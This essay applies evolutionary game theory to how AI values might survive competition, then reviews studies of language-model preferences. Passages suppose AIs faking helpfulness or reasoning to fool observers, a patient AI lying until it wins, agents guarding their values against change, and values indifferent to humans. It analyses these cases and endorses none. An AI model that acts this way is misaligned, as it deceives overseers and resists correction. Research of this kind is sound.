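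So the argument works for a machine deciding on its own, but being able to change goals can leave all the machines worse off. They could avoid this loss by becoming conformists who choose 3.33 with each other, since neither could then gain by changing back. But the argument doesn't imply that they would find this arrangement before they became spiteful.

Bargaining has a similar problem. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 can expect to get $80, unless it meets another like itself. If flexible agents split the money equally with each other and accept $20 from a demanding one, the two types earn the same in a large population when 60 percent are demanding. Both then average $32, compared with $50 in a population of only flexible agents.

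A population in which everyone refuses less than $50 would resist demanding newcomers, who would get nothing. But flexible agents, who would accept less, earn just as much there as the residents do, so their share could slowly grow by chance. For a long time, the only visible change might be that more people were willing to accept low offers, since nobody would be making them. Once flexible agents exceeded 62.5 percent of the population, a demanding newcomer would earn more than $50 on average and could spread.

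Visible honesty doesn't always help an agent either. In another of Miller's examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the nearby fields if they can't tell. An AI that can't lie will always say so when the castle is strong, so attackers will take its silence as a sign of weakness. Suppose the AI loses 30 if the castle falls and 10 if attackers raid the fields. It then loses 15 on average if everyone knows it is honest, but 10 if everyone knows it is a liar.

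Miller and colleagues go further and suggest that under extreme competition, AIs might give up almost all their original goals in favour of influencing one another. They assume that the AIs have the same technology, that even a slight disadvantage is fatal, and that the AIs don't coordinate. Their conclusion depends mostly on a further assumption, that an AI always gets more resources by giving more weight to influencing others. This is false in the lake, where a newcomer among payoff maximisers earns the most with a weight of about −0.27 and less with −0.5. Miller and colleagues say only that the AIs might converge on a single goal, and they note that a mix of aggressive and passive AIs could persist instead.

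A more modest danger is that an AI could lose its original goal through a series of changes that each looked worthwhile. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants paperclips and allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks. To make the alliance trustworthy, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose fighting would leave them with 100 of each, while giving in would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their shared goal gives each item half weight, so fighting scores 100 and giving in scores 150. They give in, and the first AI, which originally wanted only paperclips, now hates them.

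The AI could have protected itself by resolving, when it accepted the first change, never to accept a later one that its original goal would reject. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it, because the ally wanted a partner that had really stopped putting paperclips first.

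## What survives when preferences are hidden, faked or met mostly by their own kind?

If nobody can see anyone's preferences, the spiteful newcomer at the lake loses her advantage. She still fishes hard, at 4.5, but the payoff maximiser she meets assumes she is one too and stays at 4. She earns 15.75 while nearly everyone else earns 16, so spite dies out.

The populations that were stable when preferences were visible also become unstable when preferences are hidden. Among spiteful residents who all choose an effort of 4.17, a payoff maximiser whose preferences are hidden chooses 3.96 and earns 15.67, slightly more than their 15.625. Among conformists who choose 3.33, the maximiser chooses 4.17 and earns 17.36, compared with their 16.67. Selection moves both populations back towards an effort of 4.

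An effort of 4 is the Nash equilibrium of the material game, the game played by people who care only about their own payoff. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), Ely and Yilankaya showed that when preferences are hidden, a stable outcome has to be such an equilibrium. Otherwise, a newcomer who wanted to act differently could enter and earn more without anyone reacting. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya later found that every strict equilibrium, in which anyone who changes her action alone earns less, is stable when preferences are hidden.

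Some strict equilibria are worse for everyone than another equilibrium. Suppose two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stags, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If everyone hunts hares, a newcomer who hunts stags gets nothing, so the poor outcome is as stable as the good one when preferences are hidden.

These results apply to large populations. If the spiteful newcomer and one payoff maximiser were the only people at the lake, she would earn 15.75 and he would earn 15, so she would do better even if her spite were hidden. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo found that payoff maximisers resist newcomers in large finite populations, but Alger notes that this fails for many games when the population is small.

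So in a large population, an AI whose code nobody can read gains nothing by giving itself spiteful or generous goals in order to influence others.

### A small chance of being seen

Other agents may be able to read part of an AI's code, or see its reasoning only some of the time. In the lake, the effect of visibility shrinks smoothly. If the other person sees her preferences with probability p, his average response is p times as large, and repeating Alger's calculation gives a stable weight on the other's payoff of

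pk/(2 − pk)

where k is still −1/2. The weight is −0.2 when p is 1, −0.11 when p is 0.5 and −0.02 when p is 0.1.

In games with only two options, the stable outcome can change more abruptly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, so it is stable when preferences are hidden. But Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that an arbitrarily small chance of seeing preferences can destabilize an inefficient strict equilibrium like this one.

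Newcomers who don't care how the game turns out can do this with the secret handshake, by defecting unless they recognise one of their own. Against residents they earn 1, as everyone does. When two newcomers meet, each recognises the other with probability p, and they earn on average

1 + 3p − p²

This average payoff is above 1 for any p above zero, and it is 1.29 when p is 0.1. Most of the gain comes from meetings in which only one player recognises the other and cooperates, which lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4. In the stag hunt, going for a stag alone helps nobody, so the same kind of newcomer gains only if p is above 1/3.

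Cooperation isn't secure either. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, find that games like the prisoner's dilemma have no stable state when p is strictly between 0 and 1. Cooperators who can't always tell whom they have met must tolerate a small risk of defection, or they would stop cooperating with each other. A newcomer can defect rarely enough to stay within that tolerance and earn slightly more than 3. A population of partly readable AIs might therefore keep changing its values, whereas a population of unreadable ones would settle on defection.

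The results so far assume that a player who sees the other's preferences sees them correctly. *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (Pardo, 2015) shows that the upset at low visibility depends on this assumption, and that every strict equilibrium is stable if the signal is noisy enough. Suppose each player gets a signal of the other's preferences that is wrong 1 percent of the time, and one player in a thousand is a newcomer. In a thousand meetings, a newcomer mistakenly cooperates with about ten defectors and loses about 10, but meets only one fellow newcomer and gains about 2. Newcomers would spread only if they exceeded about 0.5 percent of the population. An occasional but reliable look at an agent's code can therefore matter more than constant but unreliable hints.

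### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperation can survive even when preferences are completely hidden, if people mostly meet others like themselves. Relatives and neighbours often share values, and copies of a program share all of them. Economists measure how often like meets like by the degree of assortative matching, r, which is the chance that a newcomer meets another newcomer when newcomers are extremely rare. Under random matching, r is zero.

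Alger describes a result that she and Jörgen Weibull proved in 2013. It concerns people who choose an action x, against someone who chooses y, to maximise

(1 − κ) × w(x, y) + κ × w(x, x)

The first part is a person's actual payoff. The second is the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does. This resembles Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted this way. Alger and Weibull named this type *Homo moralis* and called κ its degree of morality, which runs from 0, for pure self-interest, to 1. They proved that when preferences are hidden, the type with κ equal to r is stable against every newcomer who would act differently.

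Rare newcomers who choose an action z meet each other with probability r and residents otherwise, so they earn (1 − r) × w(z, x) + r × w(z, z) on average. Residents with κ = r already choose the action that maximizes this expression, so a newcomer who does anything else earns less.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gets a score of 3, whatever κ is. If she defects, she scores

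(1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1 = 5 − 4κ

Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between two such players only when κ is at least 1/2.

That assumes players must always cooperate or always defect. Alger and Weibull's theorem lets them randomise, which raises the threshold. With κ = 1/2, a player who defects one time in ten against a cooperator scores 3.045, so she prefers that to full cooperation. Players then always defect if κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. In between, they cooperate a share (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ) of the time, which is two thirds when κ is 1/2.

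Suppose r and κ are both 2/3, so that residents always cooperate. A newcomer who always defects meets residents in a third of her encounters, getting 5 each time, and her own kind in the rest, getting 1. She averages 2.33, less than the residents' 3, even though nobody recognises or punishes her.

This kind of morality differs from altruism. If everyone hunts hares, an altruist has no reason to go for a stag, because going alone would bring no food to her or her partner. A *Homo moralis* considers what would happen if both went, and if a stag is worth 3 to each hunter, she switches once κ is above 1/3. In the lake, however, altruists who give the other's payoff a weight of r behave exactly as *Homo moralis* does when each type is among its own kind.

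For AI systems, the important number is r, how often a new version would deal with copies of itself. If it mostly deals with copies, cooperative values could last even if nobody could read its code. If a lab releases it into a market full of other programs, r could be close to zero, and the theorem then implies that plain self-interest has the advantage.

### Faking one's preferences

When people reward those who seem to have a certain preference, others can gain by faking it. If shopkeepers give credit to customers who look prone to guilt, a customer who can fake the look gets the goods without paying.

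In Heller and Mohlin's main model, the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. Each person has preferences and a level of sophistication. Level 1 takes no effort to learn, and each higher level takes more, which leaves less effort for other skills. When people of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences perfectly and can make him believe anything about what she will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences correctly.

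Heller and Mohlin calculate the effective cost of deception by dividing each level's cost by the chance that someone at that level fools someone at level 1, then taking the lowest result. They prove that in almost any game that offers a way to punish a partner, only the outcome with the highest total payoff can be stable. That outcome is stable if and only if no player could gain more than the effective cost by deviating alone.

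In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Suppose a level 2 deceiver among cooperators fools her partner half the time, so she earns 4 on average before costs. If level 2 costs 0.6, its effective cost (the cost divided by the chance of success) is 1.2. She is left with 3.4, more than the cooperators' 3, so deception spreads. If level 2 costs 1.2, its effective cost is 2.4 and she is left with 2.8. Cooperation then survives, with everyone at level 1 and nobody deceiving anyone, provided no higher level has an effective cost below 2.

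When deception takes little effort, a population playing the prisoner's dilemma has no stable state. Even universal defection is unstable, because equally sophisticated newcomers can recognise each other and cooperate. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population cycles endlessly between naive cooperators and a mixed population whose members deceive each other.

Sophistication can also persist and leave everyone worse off. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss −1, being at level 2 reduces an agent's payoff by 1, and level 2 always deceives level 1. A population with 99 percent at level 2 can be stable. Everyone then averages −0.99, although they would all average 0 if nobody could deceive.

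The model gives successful deceivers extraordinary power, and Heller and Mohlin expect cooperation to remain stable if that power is weaker. But the model also makes cooperation easier by assuming that equally sophisticated people see each other's preferences perfectly. Without this assumption, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable, however great the disadvantage of deception.

Even if others can read an AI's reasoning, cooperation is unstable when the AI can easily fake reasoning that usually convinces people and betrayal offers a large gain. Showing more of the reasoning helps only if it makes fake reasoning harder to produce or less convincing.

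### Choosing a partner

In all these models, people take whatever partner they meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) lets them choose partners and agree on how to play, including by tossing a coin to decide who takes which role. An arrangement is stable if both partners want to keep their agreement and no two people would both prefer to leave their partners for each other.

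In one of the games, the highest total is 10, but one partner gets 8 and the other 2. Two selfish people both hold out for the larger share and get 3 each. People who care only about the total reach 10, but they are just as happy to take the 2 every time, so others can exploit them.

Wang and Wu find two types that avoid both problems:

- Morally constrained selfish people value only outcomes with the highest total, and among those they prefer the ones that pay them most.
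- Parochial efficient people want the highest total too, but only with partners of their own type. A partnership with anyone else is worth nothing to them.

When agents can see each other's types, each of these types earns at least as much as any single rival type in every stable arrangement, whatever its share of the population. Selection therefore never works against it, although a rival that earns exactly as much could still become more common by chance.

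Only the parochial type keeps this advantage when types are hidden. People then see labels, and each type has a known probability among people with a given label. Suppose the best outcome gives one partner 4 and the other 2, and a morally constrained selfish person is getting the 2. She could propose to someone with her own label that they toss a coin for the roles, which would give each of them 3 on average. But the other person might be an impostor who always takes the better role, and then she would average only 1. If q is the chance that the other person is genuine, she expects 1 + 2q from proposing, so she stays where she is when q is below 1/2, because she would expect less than 2.

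A parochial person in the same position values her present partnership at zero, so even a small chance of finding her own kind makes the move worthwhile. In a stable arrangement, people therefore pair only with others who carry the same label, and every pair that might include a parochial person reaches the highest total.

For AIs, a label could be whatever part of their code others can read. The model suggests that agents could sort themselves by quite crude labels if they cared enough about working with their own type, though it assumes that they can find new partners without penalty, which favours sorting. The values that do best under secrecy give no weight to outsiders, so if people were the outsiders, such values could be very stable and very bad for us.

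### When preferences cost something to use

A person with preferences has to work out what to do each time. Following a fixed habit, such as always fishing at 4, could take less effort. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton ask when preferences survive competition with habits. They assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences and habits.

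In a single game, preferences lose to habits. Someone who always fishes at 4.17 earns as much among the lake's spiteful residents as the residents do, so spite can no longer keep habits out, even if thinking doesn't reduce earnings. Visible spite also doesn't influence someone who always fishes at 4. If working out the best response reduces earnings even slightly, the only stable strategy is the habit of playing the material game's Nash equilibrium.

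People face many different games, though, and a habit may need a separate number for each, while a single weight on the other person's payoff can guide choices in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalize each strategy for every number it uses, and penalize strategies based on preferences a further 0.00001 for thinking.

They simulated populations of ten people over thirty rounds. Everyone played two games like the lake, with different values of k, and most people switched each round to the best response to a randomly chosen member of the population. The results depended on three things:

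- **The charge per number.** With k at −0.5 in one game and 0.5 in the other, a charge of 0.0015 was enough for preferences that take account of others to win at every mix of the two games they tried. At intermediate charges, the population usually swung between self-interested preferences and habits.
- **How strongly people affect each other.** With k close to zero in one game, the other game needed a k beyond about 0.1 in either direction. Otherwise the population ended up self-interested, or with a single habit for both games.
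- **How often each game comes up.** When one game made up only 0.005 percent of play, a single habit won. An even mix of the two games needed the highest charge, while a charge much smaller than 0.0015 was enough when one game made up 90 percent of play.

A penalty of 0.0015 on habits is 150 times the penalty on thinking, and DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this might look unrealistically large. It is small compared with the payoffs to self-interested players, which are about 0.16 in one game and 0.44 in the other. But in most of the experiments they set the penalty to roughly the lowest value at which preferences still win. The simulations therefore show which preferences win if the penalty on habits is large enough, but they don't establish how large it really is.

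Penalties for complexity also protect some inefficient populations from the secret handshake, which needs a more complicated rule than a fixed habit does. In a single game, even a small penalty keeps the handshake out of a population that always plays the Nash equilibrium, because rare newcomers meet each other too seldom to make up for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues conjecture that the same holds across several games.

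On this account, a program that does one narrow job is more likely to end up with a fixed routine, and one that deals with many kinds of situations is more likely to end up with general preferences. Others reading the code could learn from a routine what the program will do in its usual job, but they would need to find its preferences to predict what it will do in a new job.

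## How large a disturbance can a population's values absorb, and does competition between AIs select values?

An evolutionarily stable population repels newcomers that are rare enough, but a slightly larger group might still displace it. Take the stag hunt. Alger gives someone who hunts stags with probability x, and whose partner does so with probability y, a payoff of

w(x, y) = xyR + 1 − x

As before, a hare is worth 1 and catching a stag takes two hunters, but each hunter now gets R for the stag instead of 3. Universal stag hunting and universal hare hunting are both evolutionarily stable whenever R is above 1. But if R is 1.01, stag hunters can withstand an invasion only if hare hunters make up less than about 1 percent of the population.

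### From stability to a basin

To find the whole basin, we need a rule for how the shares change. The usual choice is the replicator equation, under which a type's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. If a share q of people hunt stags, stag hunters earn Rq on average and hare hunters earn 1, so

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(Rq − 1)

Stag hunting spreads only when the share of stag hunters, q, is above 1/R, so the boundary between the two basins is 0.5 when R is 2 and 0.25 when R is 4. With R at 4, a population of stag hunters would recover even if 70 percent of them suddenly switched to hares, while a population of hare hunters would shift to stag hunting if 30 percent of them switched to stags.

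A more valuable stag also helps a population of stag hunters recover faster from small disturbances. When nearly everyone hunts stag, these disturbances die away at a rate of R − 1, which is 3 when R is 4 but only 0.01 when R is 1.01. When nearly everyone hunts hare, the rate is 1 whatever the stag is worth.

When a game has a finite number of strategies, every evolutionarily stable strategy attracts nearby populations under the replicator equation. Norman (2004) points out in *Dynamically Stable Preferences* that this guarantee fails when strategies vary continuously. Preferences usually vary by degree, so a proof that they are stable against rare newcomers doesn't by itself show that they have a basin. The replicator equation also never brings back a type that has died out. If a disturbance removes every stag hunter, the population needs a new source of them before selection can act on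 them.

### When every starting point leads to the same place

When people at the lake can see each other's preferences, mild overconfidence comes to dominate the population, whatever mix of types it starts with. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel prove this in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) by eliminating types in rounds.

Let a person's bias be the amount by which she overestimates the 10 in the payoff formula, and suppose that biases range from −5 to 5. Against someone with bias s, the most profitable bias is

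(15 − 0.5s)/28

The most profitable bias is between about 0.45 and 0.63 for every s in the range. So whoever they meet, people with a bias above 0.63 earn less than they would at 0.63, and people with a bias below 0.45 earn less than they would at 0.45. Both groups die out. The survivors then meet almost nobody outside that band, and the most profitable bias against them is between about 0.525 and 0.528. Further rounds of elimination narrow the range to a single bias of about 0.526.

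The same proof works in any game where this elimination leaves only one type. It covers every rule under which types that earn more grow faster, not just the replicator equation. The initial population must include the full range of types, though some can be extremely rare. Each pair of types must also have exactly one equilibrium. The stag hunt violates this condition because two ordinary hunters could settle on either stags or hares.

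### Slow preferences, sudden changes

In *Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change*, Sandholm (1998) deals with such games by letting behaviour adjust much faster than preferences. People in his model can't see each other's preferences, only how many choose each option. Each person's bias towards one option, such as a love of stag hunting, affects her choice but doesn't count towards her material payoff.

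Sandholm proves that in a stag hunt, everyone ends up hunting stags if more than 1/R of the people hunt them at first, and hares if fewer do. Behaviour can jump along the way, even though preferences change only gradually.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that R is 2 and a village has three groups:

| Group | Share of village | Bias towards stags | Hunts stags when |
|---|---|---|---|
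| Devoted | 20% | 1.5 | always |
| Moderate | 25% | 0.2 | at least 40% of the village does |
| Unbiased | 55% | 0 | at least 50% of the village does |

At first, the devoted and the moderates hunt stags, and together they make up 45 percent of the village. They earn 0.9 on average while hare hunters earn 1, so both stag-hunting groups slowly shrink. When their combined share falls just below 40 percent, the moderates all switch to hares at once, and only the devoted, about 18 percent of the village, still hunt stags. An observer would see stag hunting decline gradually and then collapse, with no outside event to explain it.

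Sandholm shows that a jump like this requires a cluster of people who choose the losing option at first but are moderate enough to give it up. Even without a jump, people who are nearly indifferent speed up the change. If 4 percent of the village had biases within a band of width 0.1 around the point of indifference, behaviour would change five times as fast as if nobody switched. Timur Kuran attributed the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 and the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 to small shifts in preferences with outside causes. Sandholm suggests that selection within the population could also produce such shifts.

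Crowding has the opposite effect. Suppose people choose between two equally good lakes, and each gets worse as more people fish there. Those who choose the more crowded lake earn less, so their types become less common, and some nearly indifferent people switch lakes. Sandholm proves that behaviour in such games changes smoothly and approaches the balanced split, as long as each lake has some people who would fish there regardless.

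### What people can see of each other

In Norman's model, each person gets a noisy signal of her own bias and her partner's. If the signals are accurate enough, each pair of biases leads to one predictable outcome, even in the stag hunt. Norman finds that the biases supporting the better outcome then form an attracting set, while populations whose biases support the worse one aren't stable. Under Sandholm's assumptions, both outcomes are attracting. So a population of hare hunters may be stable when people know only how the population as a whole behaves, but not when they know their partners' biases fairly well.

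Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is less secure. Norman finds that in mild versions of the game, a range of biases supporting cooperation is stable but doesn't attract. A population that starts near this range stays near it but may not return to it after a disturbance. In harsher versions, the biases that lead to defection form an attracting set.

These results depend on what counts as a small disturbance. Norman measures a disturbance by how many members of the population change, not by how much each one changes. If everyone's bias moved by 0.001 to just outside the stable range, the disturbance would count as the largest possible. His theorem therefore applies when a few members change a lot, but it doesn't guarantee stability when everyone changes slightly, as would happen if a software update slightly altered every copy of an AI.

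Other work on slow preferences is consistent with the earlier results on visibility. Possajennikov (2004), in *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games*, finds the same limits on what can be stable as Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya. Norman (2012), in *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences*, extends the link between stability and efficiency to the replicator equation, assuming that some mechanism picks one outcome for every pair of preferences.

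### Neutral drift

When the people at the two lakes return to an even split, half of them prefer the north lake and half prefer the south. Those who prefer the north lake catch the same number of fish whether their preference is slight or strong. In Sandholm's model, all biases that lead to the same choice grow at the same rate. After a disturbance, the population therefore recovers its old behaviour but not necessarily its old values.

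Alger's theorems therefore exclude "behavioural alikes", newcomers whose preferences differ from the residents' but would let them act just as the residents might. Selection can't remove these newcomers because they earn as much as everyone else, so their share changes only by chance, which is called neutral drift.

Suppose each member of a new generation copies a random member of the previous one. A type with a 50 percent share typically gains or loses about 5 percentage points per generation in a population of 100, and half a point in a population of 10,000. Nothing pushes the share back toward 50 percent, so one type eventually takes over, and each type's chance of taking over equals its current share.

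For AIs, the relevant population size is the number of separate decisions about which model to copy. A million copies of one model share its values, so they count as one member. If twelve developers each based their next system on a randomly chosen existing one, the typical change would be about 14 points per generation, however many copies they ran.

Drift can go unnoticed until circumstances change. After the devoted stag hunters die out, the village is 27 percent moderates and 73 percent unbiased people, and all of them hunt hares. If the moderates' share drifted up to 45 percent, everyone would still hunt hares, so nobody would notice. But if a festival then got all the moderates to hunt stags for a day, there would be enough of them to carry on, whereas at 27 percent they would go back to hares.

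Drift could also end without differences in payoffs. Suppose that each round, 1 percent of the agents with unprotected values acquire, by chance, values that make them guard against further change. If guarding is permanent and doesn't affect earnings, half of the agents will be guarding their values after 69 rounds, whatever those values are by then. But if agents have to change their values to keep up with a changing world, guarding would reduce their earnings and selection would work against it.

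### Does competition make AIs selfish?

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems will favour selfish ones. His argument holds only if systems differ in their values, developers base new systems on the ones that did well, and selfishness helps a system do well. The first two conditions are plausible.

It is much less certain that selfishness helps a system spread. Generosity can be an advantage when others see it and work harder as a result. Even when hidden, it can survive if agents mostly interact with others like themselves. Developers and customers also influence which systems spread. If they choose systems that help them, a selfish system has to seem helpful, so its success depends on how easily it can fake helpfulness.

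McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, tested selfishness in simulations of simple learning programs, not language models. In one game, cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2. A selfish learner tried small changes to its strategy and kept those that raised its own payoff. A fair-minded learner mostly kept changes that raised the pair's total, but when one partner earned much more than the other, it prioritized narrowing the gap.

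Two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6 percent of 100,000 runs, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one learner was fair-minded, most pairs cooperated. The fair-minded learner began by cooperating occasionally, which lowered its payoff. It then made its cooperation depend on what its partner did, until cooperating gave the partner the highest payoff.

McAvoy and colleagues next let the ways of learning compete. Selfish learning won when the ways of learning changed about as fast as the strategies. When they changed more slowly, other learners routinely invaded selfish populations, and selfish learning stopped being stable in many standard games. Developers who compare AI systems after a short trial might therefore favour selfish ones, because the fair-minded ones would have lost out by cooperating early but not yet benefited from it. But even two fair-minded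 learners could get stuck hunting hares in the stag hunt, since neither can improve the outcome by changing alone.

### Could selection leave values alone?

The opposing argument starts with a patient agent, one that cares about the distant future as much as about today. Such an agent needs resources whether it wants paperclips or happy people, so it will compete as hard as a selfish agent and pursue its real goal once it has won. Selection would then change how AIs behave but not their final values, meaning what they want for its own sake.

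Besides patience, this requires the agent to know which conduct wins and to carry it out as efficiently as its rivals. Its values must also permit that conduct. For example, an AI that wants people to know the truth can lie now and tell them later, which an AI that objects to lying would refuse to do. Other agents must respond only to the agent's conduct, not to what they can see of its values.

If all of this holds, every patient agent behaves alike and earns the same. Selection would then neither remove kind values nor preserve them, leaving them subject to neutral drift. The argument also assumes that the competition ends. If it never does, a kind agent keeps postponing its kindness, and people never benefit from it.

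Both sides expect AIs to act ruthlessly during a contest, so observing this wouldn't show which side is right. A better experiment would let AIs with known, different values compete over many generations, then give the survivors choices that don't affect their success. If selection had favoured selfish values, the survivors would choose selfishly even then, and repeated runs would give the same result, whereas under neutral drift different runs would end with different values.

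### Values that come at a price

Many values do affect an agent's earnings immediately. Suppose people at the lake can't see each other's preferences. A rare altruist who gives the other person's payoff a weight of 0.1 fishes at 3.9 and earns 15.99, while everyone else fishes at 4 and earns 16. If each type grows in proportion to its earnings, her type's share halves in about 1,100 rounds. With a weight of 0.5, she earns 15.75 and the share halves in about 44 rounds. Because a weight five times as large makes the loss 25 times as large, mild altruism could last a long time through luck or inertia, but strong altruism needs some compensating advantage.

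A value can have such an advantage when it is already common. Suppose that two AIs committed to joint projects earn 4 each when they meet, an AI that works alone always earns 1, and a committed AI that meets a loner earns nothing. This is the stag hunt with R at 4. Now suppose that the committed AIs also spend an amount c per round on checking that their work is safe, and the loners don't. Commitment then spreads only if its share exceeds

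(1 + c)/4

With c at 2, the checks raise the boundary from 25 percent to 75 percent. A fully committed population still earns twice as much as the loners would, so a few loners can't invade. But it can now lose only a quarter of its members, rather than three quarters, before commitment starts to die out.

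## Do trained networks have the kind of preferences these models assume?

The models of habit and selection assume an agent with a preference function and a rule for changing it. A language model has a candidate for each. Before it writes the next token (a word or part of a word), it scores every possible token, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes the weights that produce the scores.

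Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that economists already use this formula for people whose choices are partly random. If a model must answer A or B, and the two answers have scores of u(A) and u(B), it picks A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/τ))

where τ, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. With scores of 2 and 1, the model picks A 73 percent of the time when τ is 1 and 88 percent when τ is 0.5. Economists have to infer a person's scores from her choices, but anyone with access to a model's weights can read them directly.

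But a model's scores form a preference function only if they are consistent across questions. A model could score coffee above tea on one question and below it on the next.

### How consistent are the choices?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes, showing each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the stamp collector's, whereas coin flips would produce cycles in 25 percent. When these models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

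Some choices included a future in which the model's own preference had reversed, and larger models tended to rank the reversal of a strong preference lower. This resembles the realistic agent that protects its goals, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little. They turned 100 of the same outcomes into ladders of seven rungs, each better than the one below, and compared every rung with 30 other outcomes. A model that often picks the fourth rung over another outcome should pick the fifth over it at least as often. Across 16 model configurations, all seven rungs followed this rule in only 59.5 percent of cases on average. Yet the models could tell which rungs were better, picking the better of two rungs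 from the same ladder 97 percent of the time.

This test is strict, because one extra loss in twenty trials counts as a failure, and higher rungs usually did win more often. The results are therefore better evidence against a precise preference function than against preferences of any kind. They also cast doubt on the idea that coherence simply comes with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. Scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom, on which the training text presumably contains conflicting views.

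Some inconsistencies in a model's choices don't come from its values. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models choices between investment portfolios. The models always chose a portfolio that was clearly better on return and risk, and they rarely chose in cycles. But when the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Averaging a model's answers over both orders hides the position bias, because a model that always answers "A" then looks indifferent.

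### Does the prompt choose the values?

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave six older models a 57-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure 19 values. People's answers have a typical structure, in which those who prize independence usually care less about conformity. With plain instructions, the models' answers mostly lacked this structure. When the prompt told them to answer as a person who, say, wants to protect nature, they also rated related values higher and opposing values lower. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match to the human structure, GPT-4 improved from 0.92 to 0.23 and Gemini Pro from 0.87 to 0.11. The prompt determined which of many coherent sets of values these models expressed.

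Sensitivity to context can be reasonable. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), large models' film rankings were consistent across similar wordings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.88, but correlated only about 0.3 with the films they would recommend to a general audience. A critic who loves slow dramas might likewise recommend a comedy to a general audience.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports behavior that is harder to defend. Language models read medical cases and could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers inferred from these choices how each model weighed a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The inferred weights matched 61 to 82 percent of the model's choices, while the weights it reported when asked matched only 24 to 60 percent. The researchers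 then added the model's own separate estimate of the probability of illness to the prompt. This gave the model no new information, but the model made bolder decisions, as if deferring had become a worse outcome.

Results conflict on whether models discount the future consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounts future money along a smooth curve much like a person's, but their main analysis excluded models without a consistent curve. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found no stable preference function of this kind in Qwen3 models. Models also struggle to represent another person's preferences consistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked six models to put numbers on a person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function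 fitted the answers.

### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

A model's preference ranking matters less if it affects only the choices used to measure it. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) fitted utilities to some of seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the rest. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other writing, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

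The models could have done better work, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons. The promises also affected their work, since work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with unsponsored work. Perhaps the models doubted that the sponsor would pay, but the simpler explanation is that their rankings don't motivate them in this setting.

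Rankings do seem to affect which tasks a model takes on. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose a task and then start it. The models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and they preferred abstract reflection to helping with ordinary problems. Developers had no obvious reason to train these preferences. But without the models' pretrained versions, nobody can tell which stage of training produced them. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, but on professional tasks this trend mostly disappeared once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the list.

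A language model therefore has something like a preference function for each kind of question and context, and these functions agree only partly. To measure whether its values have changed, a researcher has to ask the same questions in the same contexts before and after. If the model answers differently under a new prompt but returns to its old answer under the old prompt, the difference isn't drift. To account for context, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) puts every question into 625 different backgrounds.

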